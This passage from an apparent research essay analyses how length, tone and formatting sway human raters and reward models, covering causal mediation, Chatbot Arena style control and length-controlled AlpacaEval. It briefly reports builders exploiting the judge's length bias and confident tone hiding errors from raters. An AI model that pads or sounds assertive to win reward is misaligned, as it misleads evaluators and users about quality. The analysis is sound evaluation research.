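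Formatting may also help people read. In *What if you said that differently?*, Malaviya, Lee and colleagues (2023) compared five formats for explaining an answer about a passage, including quoted phrases with comments, a list of smaller questions, and a tree of yes-or-no questions. People reported better understanding and more trust when the format pointed to the passage and showed reasoning in depth. The answers in this part of the study were all correct, so the added trust was not misplaced. The formats also gave readers different information, so the study can't isolate the effect of layout. It does illustrate why a preference for structure need not be a mistake, because a reader who can find the supporting sentence can check the answer more easily.

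These experiments are strong evidence that style influences raters and doesn't only co-occur with what they like. Length raised confidence when correctness was held fixed, assertiveness lowered the number of errors raters reported while the actual number rose, and formatting affected choices. It is still unknown how much of the preference for longer responses in ordinary datasets comes from this influence. None of these experiments took a large sample of real preference pairs, padded one response in each without adding information, and asked the same population of raters to choose again.

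### Why raters might be swayed

Hosking and colleagues told the raters who looked for errors to check facts using Wikipedia or Google, and paid them £0.60 for each pair of responses. Median pay across the experiments was a little over £13 an hour, so £0.60 covers less than three minutes at that rate. In that time a rater had to read a prompt and two responses, check both responses for seven types of error and score their quality. Looking up even one doubtful claim would use much of that time. Raters agreed least about factual errors and most about refusals, which are easy to spot.

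When checking takes a lot of effort, a rater can use an easier cue, such as whether the writer sounds sure. This may be a reasonable habit in ordinary life, where people who know a subject often speak about it with more confidence and detail. It fails when writers can sound confident or add detail whether or not they know the subject, as happened with the hidden instructions.

*Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) gives direct evidence of how raters read. In the study, 300 people judged 1,000 pairs of responses from an existing dataset, with three people for each pair. The text stayed blurred until the rater moved the mouse over it, so the researchers could record how long each person spent on each word. Raters rarely skipped words at the start of a response but skipped more and more as it went on. On average, they skipped 21.7 words in the response they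 rejected and 15.6 in the one they chose. The researchers infer that raters often make up their minds partway through the text.

These responses averaged about 135 words, much shorter than those in *HelpSteer3-Preference*. If raters leave the end of a short response unread, they probably read even less of a long one. A rater who skips the last few paragraphs can still see them and may assume they contain something useful. But de Langis and colleagues did not vary style, so their results don't show whether skipping makes raters more sensitive to length. The blurred display also made reading slower and more awkward, which may have encouraged people to skip. Skipping did not clearly make the labels worse either. Raters who agreed with each other had read 58% of the words, compared with 57% for those who disagreed.

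The effort of looking things up can't explain every result in the table above. Raters also reported less repetition and fewer misstatements of the request in assertive responses, although the researchers found more of both. Raters can spot these errors without looking anything up, by reading the response and comparing it with the prompt. Careful comparison still takes effort, particularly when the prompt is a news article, but something else may be involved.

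Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters form an overall impression early and let it affect their other judgements, which psychologists call a halo effect. Some evidence comes from their attention checks, in which one of the two responses answered a different prompt. Raters correctly gave the mismatched responses lower scores more than 97% of the time. But they also marked them as containing more factual errors and self-contradictions than the responses beside them. Both responses came from the same model, and a reply to the wrong prompt should be no more likely to contradict itself. The instructions had also told raters to judge facts independently of the request.

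Irrelevance caused the bad impression in that test, so the result shows that an impression can spread, but not that style can start one. A spreading impression is still a plausible explanation for how raters judged the assertive responses. If a confident opening persuades a rater that a response is good, the rater may look less carefully for errors of every kind, including those that need no outside knowledge to spot.

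Both explanations imply that the influence of style depends on the situation. In an experiment that Steyvers and colleagues cite, Petty and Cacioppo (1984) gave people different numbers of strong or weak arguments for a proposal. The number mattered more to people the proposal would not affect, and the quality of the arguments mattered more to people it would. Paid annotators usually have no stake in the answers they compare, while someone who asks a chatbot about their own medication does. But that user tends to know less about the subject than a trained annotator with time to check, so caring more may not protect them from a mistake that is stated confidently.

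## The routes by which style reaches the label

In the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, longer explanations may have persuaded some people with extra reasons and impressed others with the amount of text alone. The effect of length can therefore be several effects added together, and a developer may want a reward model to learn only some of them.

### Four test cases

An editor who wants raters to choose a particular response to the question about how to sleep better could add two sentences that recommend morning light and explain when to see a clinician. This makes the response longer, but raters choose it for the extra advice. The editor could instead keep the advice the same and add the headings "Tonight" and "Every day", so that raters find what they need sooner.

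Now suppose the response wrongly claims that a glass of wine before bed improves sleep. If the editor rewrites it in a more confident tone, the rater may check it less carefully and miss the mistake. The editor could also open with a sympathetic line about how miserable a bad night is. The rater learns nothing from this line but enjoys reading it.

| Test case | Path from style to label |
|---|---|
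| Added information | more words → more useful content → label |
| Headings | headings → less time spent searching → label |
| Hidden error | confident tone → error goes unnoticed → label |
| Warm tone | warm tone → enjoyment → label |

The middle step of each path is the mediator. All four paths are influence cases, because the edit changes the rater's choice. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to the style features and the labels would give a positive coefficient in every case, and we could not identify the mediator from it.

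When style affects the label by adding information, the mediator is part of the response's substance, so a researcher can hold it fixed by editing the text. If style instead hides an error, the mediator is whether the rater notices the error, and the researcher has to act on the rater to hold it fixed, for example by pointing out the error.

A real edit usually affects the label by several routes at once. Headings can make a response easier to search and also make it look professional, and a warm opening might make a rater less critical of what follows. We simplified the four cases to consider one route at a time.

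### Direct and indirect effects

Causal inference has standard ways to divide an effect between paths. Take the hidden error, with invented numbers. Half of raters notice the error when the tone is cautious, but only 20% notice it when the tone is confident. Their approval depends on the tone and on whether they noticed:

| Tone | Approval if the rater notices the error | Approval if the rater misses it |
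|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 20% | 60% |
| Confident | 20% | 70% |

The total effect is the difference that the tone makes when everything downstream of it is free to change:

total effect = P(approve | do(confident)) − P(approve | do(cautious))

= (0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 70%) − (0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 60%) = 60% − 40% = 20 points

The controlled direct effect is the difference that the tone makes when we set the mediator to the same value m for everyone:

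controlled direct effect = P(approve | do(confident), do(noticing = m)) − P(approve | do(cautious), do(noticing = m))

If we point out the error to every rater, the controlled direct effect of tone is zero. If we could stop every rater from noticing the error, it would be 10 points. A controlled direct effect therefore means little unless we know the value at which the researcher fixed the mediator, which here is whether raters notice the error.

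Natural effects let the mediator vary as it would have done under one of the two tones. Write Y for approval, M for noticing, and Y(confident, M(cautious)) for a rater's approval of the confident text if they noticed errors just as they would have in the cautious text. Then, averaging over raters:

natural direct effect = Y(confident, M(cautious)) − Y(cautious, M(cautious)) = 45% − 40% = 5 points

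natural indirect effect = Y(cautious, M(confident)) − Y(cautious, M(cautious)) = 52% − 40% = 12 points

The natural direct effect is how much a confident tone would increase preference for a response if raters still caught its error as often as they do when the tone is cautious. The natural indirect effect is how much preference would increase if the tone stayed cautious but raters missed the error as often as they do when the tone is confident.

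The effects through the separate routes add up to 17 points, but the total effect is 20. The other 3 points come from an interaction, because a confident tone pleases only the raters who miss the error and also makes more raters miss it. Anyone who reports one route's share of an effect has to decide where to count the interaction.

### Removing the whole effect of length

A path-specific effect does the same for a graph with several mediators. We let one mediator respond to the change in style and keep the others as they were. Suppose that adding 100 words to a response raises its reward by 0.50, again with invented numbers:

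| Route | Added reward |
|---|---|
| The words carry useful information | 0.25 |
| The words make the response easier to follow | 0.10 |
| The words give a false impression of expertise | 0.15 |
| Total | 0.50 |

We assume the routes don't interact, so the parts add up exactly. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward gap of 0.50 means the longer response wins 62% of otherwise even comparisons. If we removed only the false impression, the gap would be 0.35 and the longer response would win 59%. If we removed the whole effect of length, it would win 50%, but we would also discard 0.35 of reward that we may have wanted to keep.

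The 0.50 figure also depends on which words people usually add. If the extra 100 words only repeat earlier ones, they add no new information and don't make anything easier to follow, so raters add at most 0.15. A reward model that has learned only the average effect of length still adds 0.50.

Subtracting 0.50 for every 100 words removes the credit that length alone predicts, so a long response with a typical amount of information for its length scores the same as a short response that leaves the information out. A response still gets some credit for carrying more information than is typical for its length. If 100 extra words carry twice the usual amount, raters add 0.75, and 0.25 remains after the subtraction. Raters add only 0.15 for 100 words of padding, which becomes −0.35.

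The routes can also join. Useful information may make a response seem expert, and that impression is then partly deserved. Someone who wants to block the impression route has to decide whether to block the deserved part too.

### Style control on Chatbot Arena

The largest public attempt to remove the effects of style is on Chatbot Arena. In August 2024, LMSYS added style to the Bradley-Terry model behind its rankings:

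P(A beats B) = sigmoid(strength of A − strength of B + sum over style features of γ × difference in the feature)

For each feature, LMSYS calculates the difference as (A's count − B's count) / (A's count + B's count), then normalises it. Before normalising, responses of 500 and 520 tokens differ by only 0.02 on this measure, while responses of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. Each feature has a coefficient, γ, but the style-controlled ranking uses only the strengths.

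When LMSYS left formatting out of the regression, the coefficient for length rose only slightly, from 0.249 to 0.267. The coefficients for formatting depended much more on what else was in the regression. The one for lists was 0.111 without length and 0.031 with it. Lists could still matter more than the smaller figure suggests, because it compares responses of equal length and so leaves out any effect that lists have by making responses longer.

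The rankings changed considerably (several models can share a rank):

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

The choice of language model affects the vote partly through style, so style is a mediator. The adjusted strength is meant to be the model's direct effect on the vote when both responses have the same style. The ranks don't show whether Grok-2-mini's answers were longer because they were padded or because they covered more. If they were padded, its fall is a useful correction, but if they covered more, the adjustment took away credit that users had given for substance.

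LMSYS acknowledges part of this problem in its caveat about step-by-step reasoning. It also writes that "the definition of a confounder is to some extent up to our interpretation". Which effects of style a ranking should count is open to interpretation, but whether something is a common cause of style and votes is a question of fact. LMSYS hoped to run randomised trials of length and formatting, which could measure the total effect of a specific edit.

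In 2025, Arena extended the method to emoji and tone. Gemini 2.0 Flash sorted each chatbot's side of a conversation into one of five tones, from very negative to very positive. Adding these features lowered the ranks of Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick and raised Claude 3.7's rank. A positive tone kept a strong positive coefficient even when Arena removed the formatting features. Neutral responses lost to those in every other tone except negative.

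The warm-tone test case could explain much of this, but Arena also suggests that neutral responses may seem disengaged or unhelpful to users. If they were in fact less helpful, the analysis would be attributing a difference in substance to tone. When a user writes "Roast me", a harsh tone is part of the task. The analysis uses a single coefficient for each tone across all of these situations.

Arena still uses style control. In August 2025, its *Leaderboard Changelog* announced that the search ranking would default to the ordinary Bradley-Terry model because style had different effects there. This implies that style control was the default elsewhere. In *Text style control is out of sync*, andreferretti pointed out that the style-controlled dataset was missing Gemini 3.5 Flash, which joined the text ranking in May 2026, and an Arena maintainer added it.

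Also in May 2026, Arena added two corrections for votes collected in the middle of ordinary chats. One removes an advantage for the response on the left. Screen position is unrelated to quality, so removing its whole effect loses no information about quality. The other removes an advantage for models made by the same organisation as the model that wrote the previous turns. This correction is less clearly justified, since a user might reasonably value a consistent conversation.

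Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar ranking, based on votes by users of the company's own chat application. Responses 2,000 tokens longer than the alternative won 67% of the time, and those 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. Controlling for length alone moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth.

Scale AI also controlled for loading time and found that users tended to prefer the response that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that users may subconsciously take a longer wait as a sign of deeper thought. This would be an unusually clear case of a false impression, because a delay adds nothing to the text. But the votes are observational, so slow responses could also win because they are better, if a model takes longer when it does more useful work on a prompt.

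### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

The length correction in AlpacaEval follows similar logic. Dubois and colleagues wanted to know what a model's win rate would be if its responses were as long as the baseline's. Their regression is:

P(judge prefers the model) = sigmoid(model term + φ × tanh(length difference / its standard deviation) + instruction term)

The tanh function levels off, so each extra word matters less as the gap in length grows. The corrected win rate leaves out the length term. Like Arena's adjusted strengths, it estimates the model's direct effect. It doesn't estimate the effect of length or separate the routes by which length might affect the judge.

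The correction brought AlpacaEval's ranking closer to Chatbot Arena's. Across 38 models, the rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although the increase could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Arena's rankings did not control for style at that time, so any preference its voters had for length still affected them. The better match suggests that AlpacaEval rewarded length more than those voters did, though they may have rewarded it too. Dubois and colleagues note that AlpacaEval's developers originally did not control for length because people had shown similar biases, and that model builders later exploited the judge's bias in ways that probably would not have worked on people.

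Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, argue that length matters mainly because of what the extra words contain. They divide the quality of a response into two parts:

quality ∝ desirability + information mass

Desirability covers qualities that don't depend on length, such as correctness, consistency and the absence of toxic language. Information mass is the amount of information in the response, measured as conditional entropy, which is how much information the text contains that the prompt does not already determine.

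In one test of this idea, GPT-4 wrote responses under different instructions and also served as the judge. Pasting the same response three times made it much longer without adding information, and it lost to the original more often than it won. Asking for long answers full of unrelated detail also lowered the win rate. Asking for a detailed answer raised it, and asking for a concise one lowered it. GPT-4's judgments therefore did not depend on length alone. But three copies of an answer are obviously defective, so this is a weak test of subtler padding, such as a closing paragraph that rephrases the main point.

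The two-part formula also does not account for some of the routes in the invented example. It defines desirability as the probability that the judge will accept the response, so a confident tone that gets a response accepted by hiding an error has raised its "quality". Conditional entropy does not measure usefulness either, because an irrelevant fact can be as hard to predict as a relevant one. Hu and colleagues report that all ten reward models they tested scored detailed answers above default ones and default ones above concise ones. They call this length bias, although they also say the detailed answers contained more information.

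They also asked people to compare GPT-4's responses under different instructions with its default responses. A second comparison, which they call AdapAlpaca, used a reference answer from the same 200-word length band as the response. Their "Quality Enhancement" prompt asks for a detailed, relevant and logical answer.

| Instruction to GPT-4 | People, default reference | Length-controlled AlpacaEval | People, reference of similar length |
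|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 35.2% | 29.6% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 54.1% | 56.0% |
| Quality Enhancement | 66.7% | 49.4% | 58.9% |

Hu and colleagues treat the gap between 10.8% and 35.2% as evidence that length-controlled AlpacaEval is unreliable. However, people who saw the default reference compared responses of different lengths, whereas the corrected win rate estimates what would happen at equal length. A fairer comparison is with people who saw a reference of similar length. This reduces the gap from 24 points to about 6 for concise responses, and from 7 to about 2 for detailed ones. For Quality Enhancement, the gap is still 9.5 points, so the correction probably removes some of what people valued in those responses.

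Even the matched comparison is imperfect. A 60-word answer and a 190-word answer fall in the same band. GPT-4 also had to write each reference to a prescribed length, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that shortening or expanding an answer may alter its meaning or quality. If length affects preferences mainly through information, as they argue, matching lengths also removes differences in information that users may want a benchmark to reward.

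### Prompts that call for a longer answer

How much of the length effect is worth keeping may depend on the prompt. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, contrast "Explain to me like I'm five", where they expect people to want a long answer, with "What gives non-pepper things like garlic their spice?", where a direct one will do. They built a reward model that estimates from the prompt how much length should count:

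reward = quality score + w(prompt) × length score

During training, they pushed the quality score to have no correlation with length and the length score to have a strong one. The weight w comes from a separate output that depends only on the prompt. They then compared this adaptive model on WebGPT with an ordinary one and the two length-removing methods mentioned earlier:

| Reward model | Overall accuracy | Failures where people chose the shorter answer | Failures where people chose the longer answer |
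|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 64.2% | 19.5% |
| Trained on length-balanced pairs | 59.1% | 37.2% | 44.3% |
| Length output discarded | 57.9% | 39.1% | 45.1% |
| Adaptive | 63.2% | 46.6% | 30.5% |

The paper calls pairs "length-sensitive" if people chose the longer answer and "length-neutral" otherwise, so the names don't necessarily describe two types of prompt. A direct question could count as length-sensitive because its longer answer happened to be correct. Any model that stops favouring length will also tend to fail more often where the longer answer won, so the increase in failures from 19.5% to about 45% doesn't by itself show that people wanted length on those prompts.

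Overall accuracy is better evidence. Removing the effect of length on every prompt lowered accuracy by three or four points. The adaptive model avoided this loss even though its scores had almost no overall correlation with length, which fits the idea that length is a better guide on some prompts than on others. The comparison with an ordinary reward model is less consistent. With two other base models, Llama-3-8B and Vicuna-13B, the adaptive version was slightly less accurate than the ordinary one, though still more accurate than both versions that removed the effect of length on every prompt.

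Bu and colleagues also trained language models against these reward models. The average response length was 228 with the adaptive reward model and 261 with the ordinary one. With GPT-4o as judge, the adaptive version's responses won 37% of comparisons and lost 28%, and the rest were ties.

An adaptive weight changes how much length counts but doesn't separate the routes. In the invented example, a prompt that asks for detail might raise the effect of 100 extra words from 0.50 to 0.70, and one that asks for a single fact might reduce it to zero. On the first prompt, 100 words of padding would still have the full effect of 0.70.

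### When no edit can isolate a route

Separating the routes requires texts that differ in only one respect. This is easy for headings, which an editor can add without changing the rest of the text, and fairly easy for some mathematical answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) had a language model expand correct solutions to grade-school problems from an average of 171 words to 477. They then tested whether reward models preferred the correct solution to an incorrect one equally often in both versions.

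An older reward model favoured the longer solutions. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for verbosity, penalised them and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Fein and colleagues describe length bias as "not well-explained by a mere spurious correlation", and they aim for length to make no difference to the reward when correctness is held constant. But the longer of two equally correct solutions may explain a step that the shorter one skips, and a reward model that gave credit for the explanation would also fall short of this aim.

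The controlled direct effect of length is the effect of changing a response's length while holding its information fixed. For many responses, this effect has no definite value over some range of lengths, because no text of those lengths could contain the same information. For example, a ten-word answer can't contain all the information in a 300-word recipe. We therefore can't say how raters would respond to a ten-word recipe that was just as complete, and collecting more labels won't help.

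A regression will estimate an effect of length even when no short response has the same content as a longer one. Dubois and colleagues showed this by cutting GPT-4's responses to a few characters, except where the response was much better than the baseline's and about as long. The truncated responses lost because they no longer answered the question, but the regression attributed the losses to short length. The length-controlled win rate was therefore 25.9%, compared with an ordinary win rate of 3.7%. Penalising large length coefficients reduced the length-controlled rate to 12.2%.

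Tone raises a similar problem. Fein and colleagues introduced the same answers with either "The answer is ..." or "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is ...". Reward models were on average 22.6% less accurate at picking the correct answer when it was hedged. But the hedge also tells the reader how far to rely on the answer, and the researchers don't treat it as pure style either. By their standard, a good reward model should prefer the direct version when the answer is right and the hedged version when it is wrong.

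Even a well-defined effect can be hard to measure when the mediator is in the rater's mind, such as whether they notice an error. No one can read a confident response and notice exactly the errors they would have noticed in a cautious version. An experiment could point out the error to a random half of raters, but being told about a mistake may affect a rater differently from finding it.

These difficulties are smaller if researchers study a specific edit instead of "length" or "tone". Deleting a repeated paragraph and deleting a safety warning may shorten a response by the same amount, but they remove different things from it. The total effect of either edit is well defined, and a randomised experiment could measure it.

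## What "spurious" means, and whether a real influence can be spurious

Suppose a randomised experiment showed that raters choose a response more often after an editor adds headings to it. A statistician would conclude that the correlation between headings and preference labels is at least partly genuine. Many papers on reward models would still call it spurious, because they use the word differently.

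### Correlation without causation

The statistician Karl Pearson used "spurious" in 1897 for a correlation that arises from arithmetic. If three quantities x, y and z are unrelated, the ratios x/z and y/z will still correlate across many cases, because a large z makes both of them small. The correlation is about 0.5 if all three quantities vary by the same proportion around their averages. Exclamation marks per 100 words and bold phrases per 100 words could correlate in this way even if the two counts were unrelated to each other and to length. *Correlations Genuine and Spurious in Pearson and Yule* (Aldrich, 1995) traces the history of this idea and of other misleading correlations that Pearson and his contemporary G. Udny Yule examined.

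In *Spurious Correlation*, Simon (1954) treated a correlation between two variables as genuine if they are causally related. To find out whether they are, a researcher places them in a wider system with more variables and equations, and makes enough assumptions to estimate the relationships in it.

In the invented example of raters who approve or reject responses, the variable to add is completeness. Among equally complete responses, the 30-point gap in approval between long and short ones vanishes in the co-occurrence case, so the correlation is spurious, but it remains in the influence case, so the correlation is genuine. If the raters are a mixture of both kinds, the correlation is partly spurious and partly genuine.

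A spurious correlation in this sense can still be useful. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, give the example of tides and moonlight. The phase of the moon affects both the range of the tides and the brightness of the night, so the two correlate, although lighting the beach would not change the tides. A person could still predict the tides fairly well from the brightness. Similarly, in the co-occurrence case, length helps identify complete responses until someone starts padding responses. *Reward Bias Substitution* uses "spurious" for such features when it describes reward models that rely on "spurious features that each carry some signal about quality".

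### Why machine learning papers call a correlation spurious

Few machine learning papers use the statistical definition. Bell and Wang searched an academic database for papers that mentioned spurious correlations, spurious features or shortcuts, and found 287 relevant ones. They read 65 closely to work out why researchers objected to a correlation, then sorted the other 222 by the same reasons.

| Reason for calling a correlation spurious | Papers | Share |
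|---|---|---|
| It does not hold on new data (generalizability) | 126 | 44% |
| It is irrelevant to the task (relevance) | 104 | 36% |
| Using it causes harm (harmfulness) | 80 | 28% |
| A person would not use it (human-likeness) | 53 | 18% |
| It is not causal | 12 | 4% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some papers gave several reasons. Many papers never defined the term, so Bell and Wang inferred the reason from how the researchers motivated their work. The sample covers research on both images and language, so the shares may differ for papers on reward models.

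In a typical example of a spurious correlation, all the reasons for calling it spurious apply. One model learned to predict pneumonia partly from a metal token that technicians place in the corner of chest X-rays, in slightly different positions at different hospitals. The token has nothing to do with the lungs, the pattern may fail at another hospital, no doctor would diagnose from it, and a wrong diagnosis could hurt a patient. A real influence is harder to classify because only some of these reasons apply.

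A reward model that favours length meets the standard of human-likeness, because it uses the same cues as human raters, who do respond to length and tone. Some of the papers that Bell and Wang place in this group apply a stricter test, requiring that people would give the feature as a reason for their answer. Length might fail that test, since raters may not realise that it swayed them. Bell and Wang also question whether a model should copy people at all when their judgements are biased.

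Whether the influence generalises depends on which new data we consider. In the invented influence case, padding a short response raises approval to 70%, so the learned pattern still holds for similar raters. It could fail with raters who have more time or know the subject better. Bell and Wang complain that researchers rarely say under which new conditions a correlation should hold. No correlation holds under all conditions, so every correlation would be spurious unless we limited which conditions count.

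Relevance depends on the task. Bell and Wang describe a photograph of someone posing with a fish they have caught, taken from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. The label is "tench", the species of fish, and ImageNet has no label for an angler, so only the fish counts as relevant, although the photographer presumably cared about the person too. Similarly, an answer's length is relevant to predicting whether raters will choose it but may be irrelevant to judging whether it is correct.

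Whether an influence is harmful depends on its effects. People post a lot of online abuse about minority groups, so mentions of these groups correlate with abuse. The correlation is real and stable, but a filter that relies on it will remove innocent posts. This is the closest parallel to style's real influence on preference labels, because the objection is to using a correlation that everyone agrees exists. A confident tone that hides an error would be harmful, but headings that help people find the advice they need would not.

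### When quality replaces the label

Papers on reward models often reach their verdict by changing what the reward model is supposed to predict. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, do this explicitly. Their method, Crome, starts from a causal graph that contains a query, an answer and a "ground-truth reward". They divide the features of the answer into causal attributes, such as factuality and relevance, and spurious attributes, such as length and formatting. The spurious attributes correlate with preferences in the training data but are "not intrinsically determining quality". The graph then assumes:

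true reward = f(query, causal attributes)

Once we know the query and the causal attributes, length and formatting therefore tell us nothing more about the true reward.

No experiment on raters could refute this assumption. If raters chose padded responses more often, that would show that length affects the label, but the equation is about the true reward, a measure of quality that nobody observes. Srivastava and colleagues sometimes treat quality and the label as interchangeable, as when they write of attributes found in "ground truth/human preferences", but the two differ when an unwanted attribute influences the label.

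Srivastava and colleagues also assume that the link between causal attributes and reward would stay the same with another labeler or another source of answers, while correlations that involve spurious attributes might change. In the co-occurrence case, a language model that wrote short but complete answers would break the correlation between length and label. In the influence case, the effect of length would survive this change, because raters respond to length itself. It would also survive a change of raters if the new raters shared this tendency. Length would then have the stability that Srivastava and colleagues assume for causal attributes.

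Crome uses a language model to list the causal attributes, and trains the reward model partly on answers rewritten to differ in them. Suppose the list includes clarity, and headings make an answer clearer. The equation can still hold, because it allows headings to affect the true reward through the listed attributes, though not in any other way. Adding headings would then raise the true reward, so a reward model that ignored them entirely would be wrong.

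In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) draw a graph with separate variables for the true reward and the human label. An arrow runs directly from spurious factors such as length to the label, to represent bias in human judgement. Yet they define spurious correlations as associations that "do not reflect true causal relationships". By Simon's test this is a contradiction, since the arrow from length to the label is a causal relationship. The graph and the definition are consistent only if the relationship that matters is between the response and the true reward. A footnote explains that "true" means what the user believes to be true, so the method needs someone to supply that belief.

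*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) similarly defines length bias as the tendency to give long responses high scores "regardless of the actual helpfulness". It measures this and other biases by counting characters, line breaks, exclamation marks and the asterisks that mark bold text. These counts are precise, but they don't show whether favouring a feature is a bias. The paper notes that bold text often emphasises important points, which could make a response more helpful.

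### Counterfactual invariance

Counterfactual invariance is a precise way to require a model to ignore something. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, introduced it to explain a common kind of test, in which researchers change part of a text that should not matter and check whether the model's prediction changes. Let Z be the attribute to ignore, and let X(z) be the text as it would have been if Z had been set to z and everything else had been left alone. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant to Z if, for all values z and z′:

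f(X(z)) = f(X(z′))

If Z is length, a reward model meets this requirement when it gives the long and short versions of a response the same score. Here "everything else" means everything that does not depend on Z, so the two scores must match even if making the response longer also adds information.

The definition does not specify which attribute should be Z. Veitch and colleagues describe Z as information that "should not influence predictions", and they assume this before training begins. If Z is a person's sex or race, the requirement is equivalent to a standard called counterfactual fairness. Suppose an employer's past recruiters rejected women because they were women. Sex then really influenced the hiring records, and a model that used it would predict those records more accurately. The reasons to ignore sex are legal and ethical, and analysing the records would not reveal them. Similarly,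 making a reward model invariant to length applies a judgement about length without testing it.

Veitch and colleagues use product reviews to show two ways the attribute and the label can become correlated. The label is whether readers marked a review as helpful, and the attribute, Z, is the reviewer's sentiment. Sentiment can affect the label through the text, if enthusiastic reviewers write longer, more detailed reviews that readers find more helpful. The type of product can also be a confounder, if books get more positive reviews than other products and people who buy books are more likely to mark reviews as helpful. They write that whether each of these dependencies is spurious is "a problem-specific judgement" for the analyst.

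They also define a "purely spurious" association, meant to capture the case where Z has no useful effect through the text. An association is purely spurious if, once we know Z and the part of the text that Z does not affect, the rest of the text adds no information about the label. In the co-occurrence case, that unaffected part is completeness, which already explains the label, so the condition holds.

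In the influence case, whether the association is purely spurious depends on what Z measures. Suppose Z is the writer's inclination to be verbose, which affects length without fixing it exactly. Two equally verbose writers can then produce responses of different lengths, and raters will prefer the longer one, so the association is not purely spurious. But if Z is the exact length, it includes everything about the response that sways the raters, and the rest of the text adds no information about their preference. The condition then holds in the influence case too, so testing it with exact length would not distinguish the two cases.

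Invariance can also discard useful information. Veitch and colleagues prove that an invariant predictor ignores any part of the text that Z affects, even if that part is useful under all the conditions they consider. In the review example, a predictor that is invariant to sentiment has to ignore the extra detail that enthusiasm produced.

Their experiments show when invariance helps. They took Amazon reviews of clothing, shoes and jewellery and made the threshold for counting a review as helpful depend on its star rating, which created a correlation between sentiment and helpfulness. When they reversed the correlation in the test data, an ordinary model did worse than chance, while models trained towards invariance were more accurate. They could reverse the correlation by moving the thresholds, without changing how readers reacted to a review. In the influence case, the correlation lasts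 as long as raters keep reacting to style in the same way, so invariance would not improve predictions of their choices in this way.

An invariant reward model can still give scores that correlate with length. In the co-occurrence case, suppose a reward model ignores length and gives complete responses 0.8 and incomplete ones 0.3. Padding never changes its scores, so it is invariant. Yet long responses average 0.70 and short ones 0.40, because long responses are more often complete. Wang and colleagues train their reward model to have the same distribution of scores at every length, which would penalise this one. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge the problem in their own method, which assumes that the untouched part of the text is unrelated to Z. When that assumption is false, the method discards more information than necessary.

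### Three targets

These disagreements become easier to settle if we ask what a correlation is spurious relative to. A target is whatever the reward model is meant to predict. For any target T, the effect of length is:

effect of length on T = E[T | do(long)] − E[T | do(short)]

Here E[...] is an average. If length predicts T in the data but has no effect on T, the correlation is spurious relative to T. The invented example, with completeness standing in for quality, gives these results:

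| Target | Gap between long and short in the data | Gap when a coin toss sets the length |
|---|---|---|
| Approval, co-occurrence case | 30 points | 0 points |
| Approval, influence case | 30 points | 30 points |
| Completeness, either case | 60 points | 0 points |

Length is spurious relative to the label only in the co-occurrence case, but it is spurious relative to completeness in both cases, because padding never makes a response more complete. Crome's classification of length as spurious can therefore be correct relative to quality even if length has a large effect on raters, but it doesn't explain why length predicts the label.

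The target could also be benefit to the user, which is not the same as quality. The four edits to the answer about sleep show how the targets differ. In this table, quality means correct, relevant and complete advice.

| Edit | Label | Quality | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add useful advice | Chosen more often | Rises | Rises if the user can follow it |
| Add headings | Chosen more often | Unchanged | Rises, since the user finds the advice sooner |
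| State the false claim about wine more confidently | Chosen more often | Unchanged | Falls if the user believes it |
| Open with a sympathetic line | Chosen more often | Unchanged | May rise slightly |

A broader definition of quality would change the third column. Raters for *HelpSteer3-Preference* had instructions to favour the better-formatted of two correct responses, so headings could directly improve quality in that dataset.

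In the example of the false claim about wine, the confident tone is spurious relative to quality, because the advice is equally wrong in either tone. It is not spurious relative to the user's benefit, because it makes the user more likely to drink wine before bed and sleep badly. The tone has a real effect on the user, but that effect is harmful, while its effect on the label is positive. A reward model that was invariant to tone would give both versions the same score, whereas one that scored responses by the user's benefit would score the confident version lower, so invariance is too weak a requirement here.

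Bell and Wang's conclusion that spuriousness is "in the eye of the beholder" is true of the choice of target, about which people can reasonably disagree. But once they agree on a target, whether style affects it is a question of fact. Two developers who both want to predict correctness should reach the same conclusion about padding, even if one likes long answers and the other finds them tedious.

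### Labels as measurements

There is a good case for calling the influence of style spurious if we think of a label as a measurement. A thermometer in direct sunlight shows a higher temperature than the air around it. The sunlight really does cause the high reading, but nobody would conclude that the air is warmer than a shaded thermometer shows. A preference label could be a similar instrument, one that responds to quality but also to other things. With length as the only source of error, the Bradley-Terry model becomes:

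P(A chosen over B) = sigmoid(quality of A − quality of B + b × (length of A − length of B))

Here b is how strongly length sways the raters when quality is equal. An ordinary reward model trained on these labels learns quality plus b times length. If b is positive, the model overrates long responses for the same reason that the thermometer overstates the temperature. Psychologists likewise call variation in questionnaire answers "spurious" when it comes from how the questions are asked, even though the wording really did affect the answers.

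This argument needs a second measurement of quality. We can't tell from the labels how much of the effect of length is error, because people would make the same choices if b were zero and longer responses were better to the same extent. We can check the thermometer against another one in the shade, and a factual answer by looking up the facts. Hosking and colleagues made their own check of this kind, so their results on assertive responses are evidence of measurement error.

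It is less clear what the second measurement would be for a birthday poem or a message of sympathy. If readers enjoy a warm tone, their enjoyment may be part of what makes the writing good. Anyone who calls the effect of tone an error has to say what the label failed to measure.

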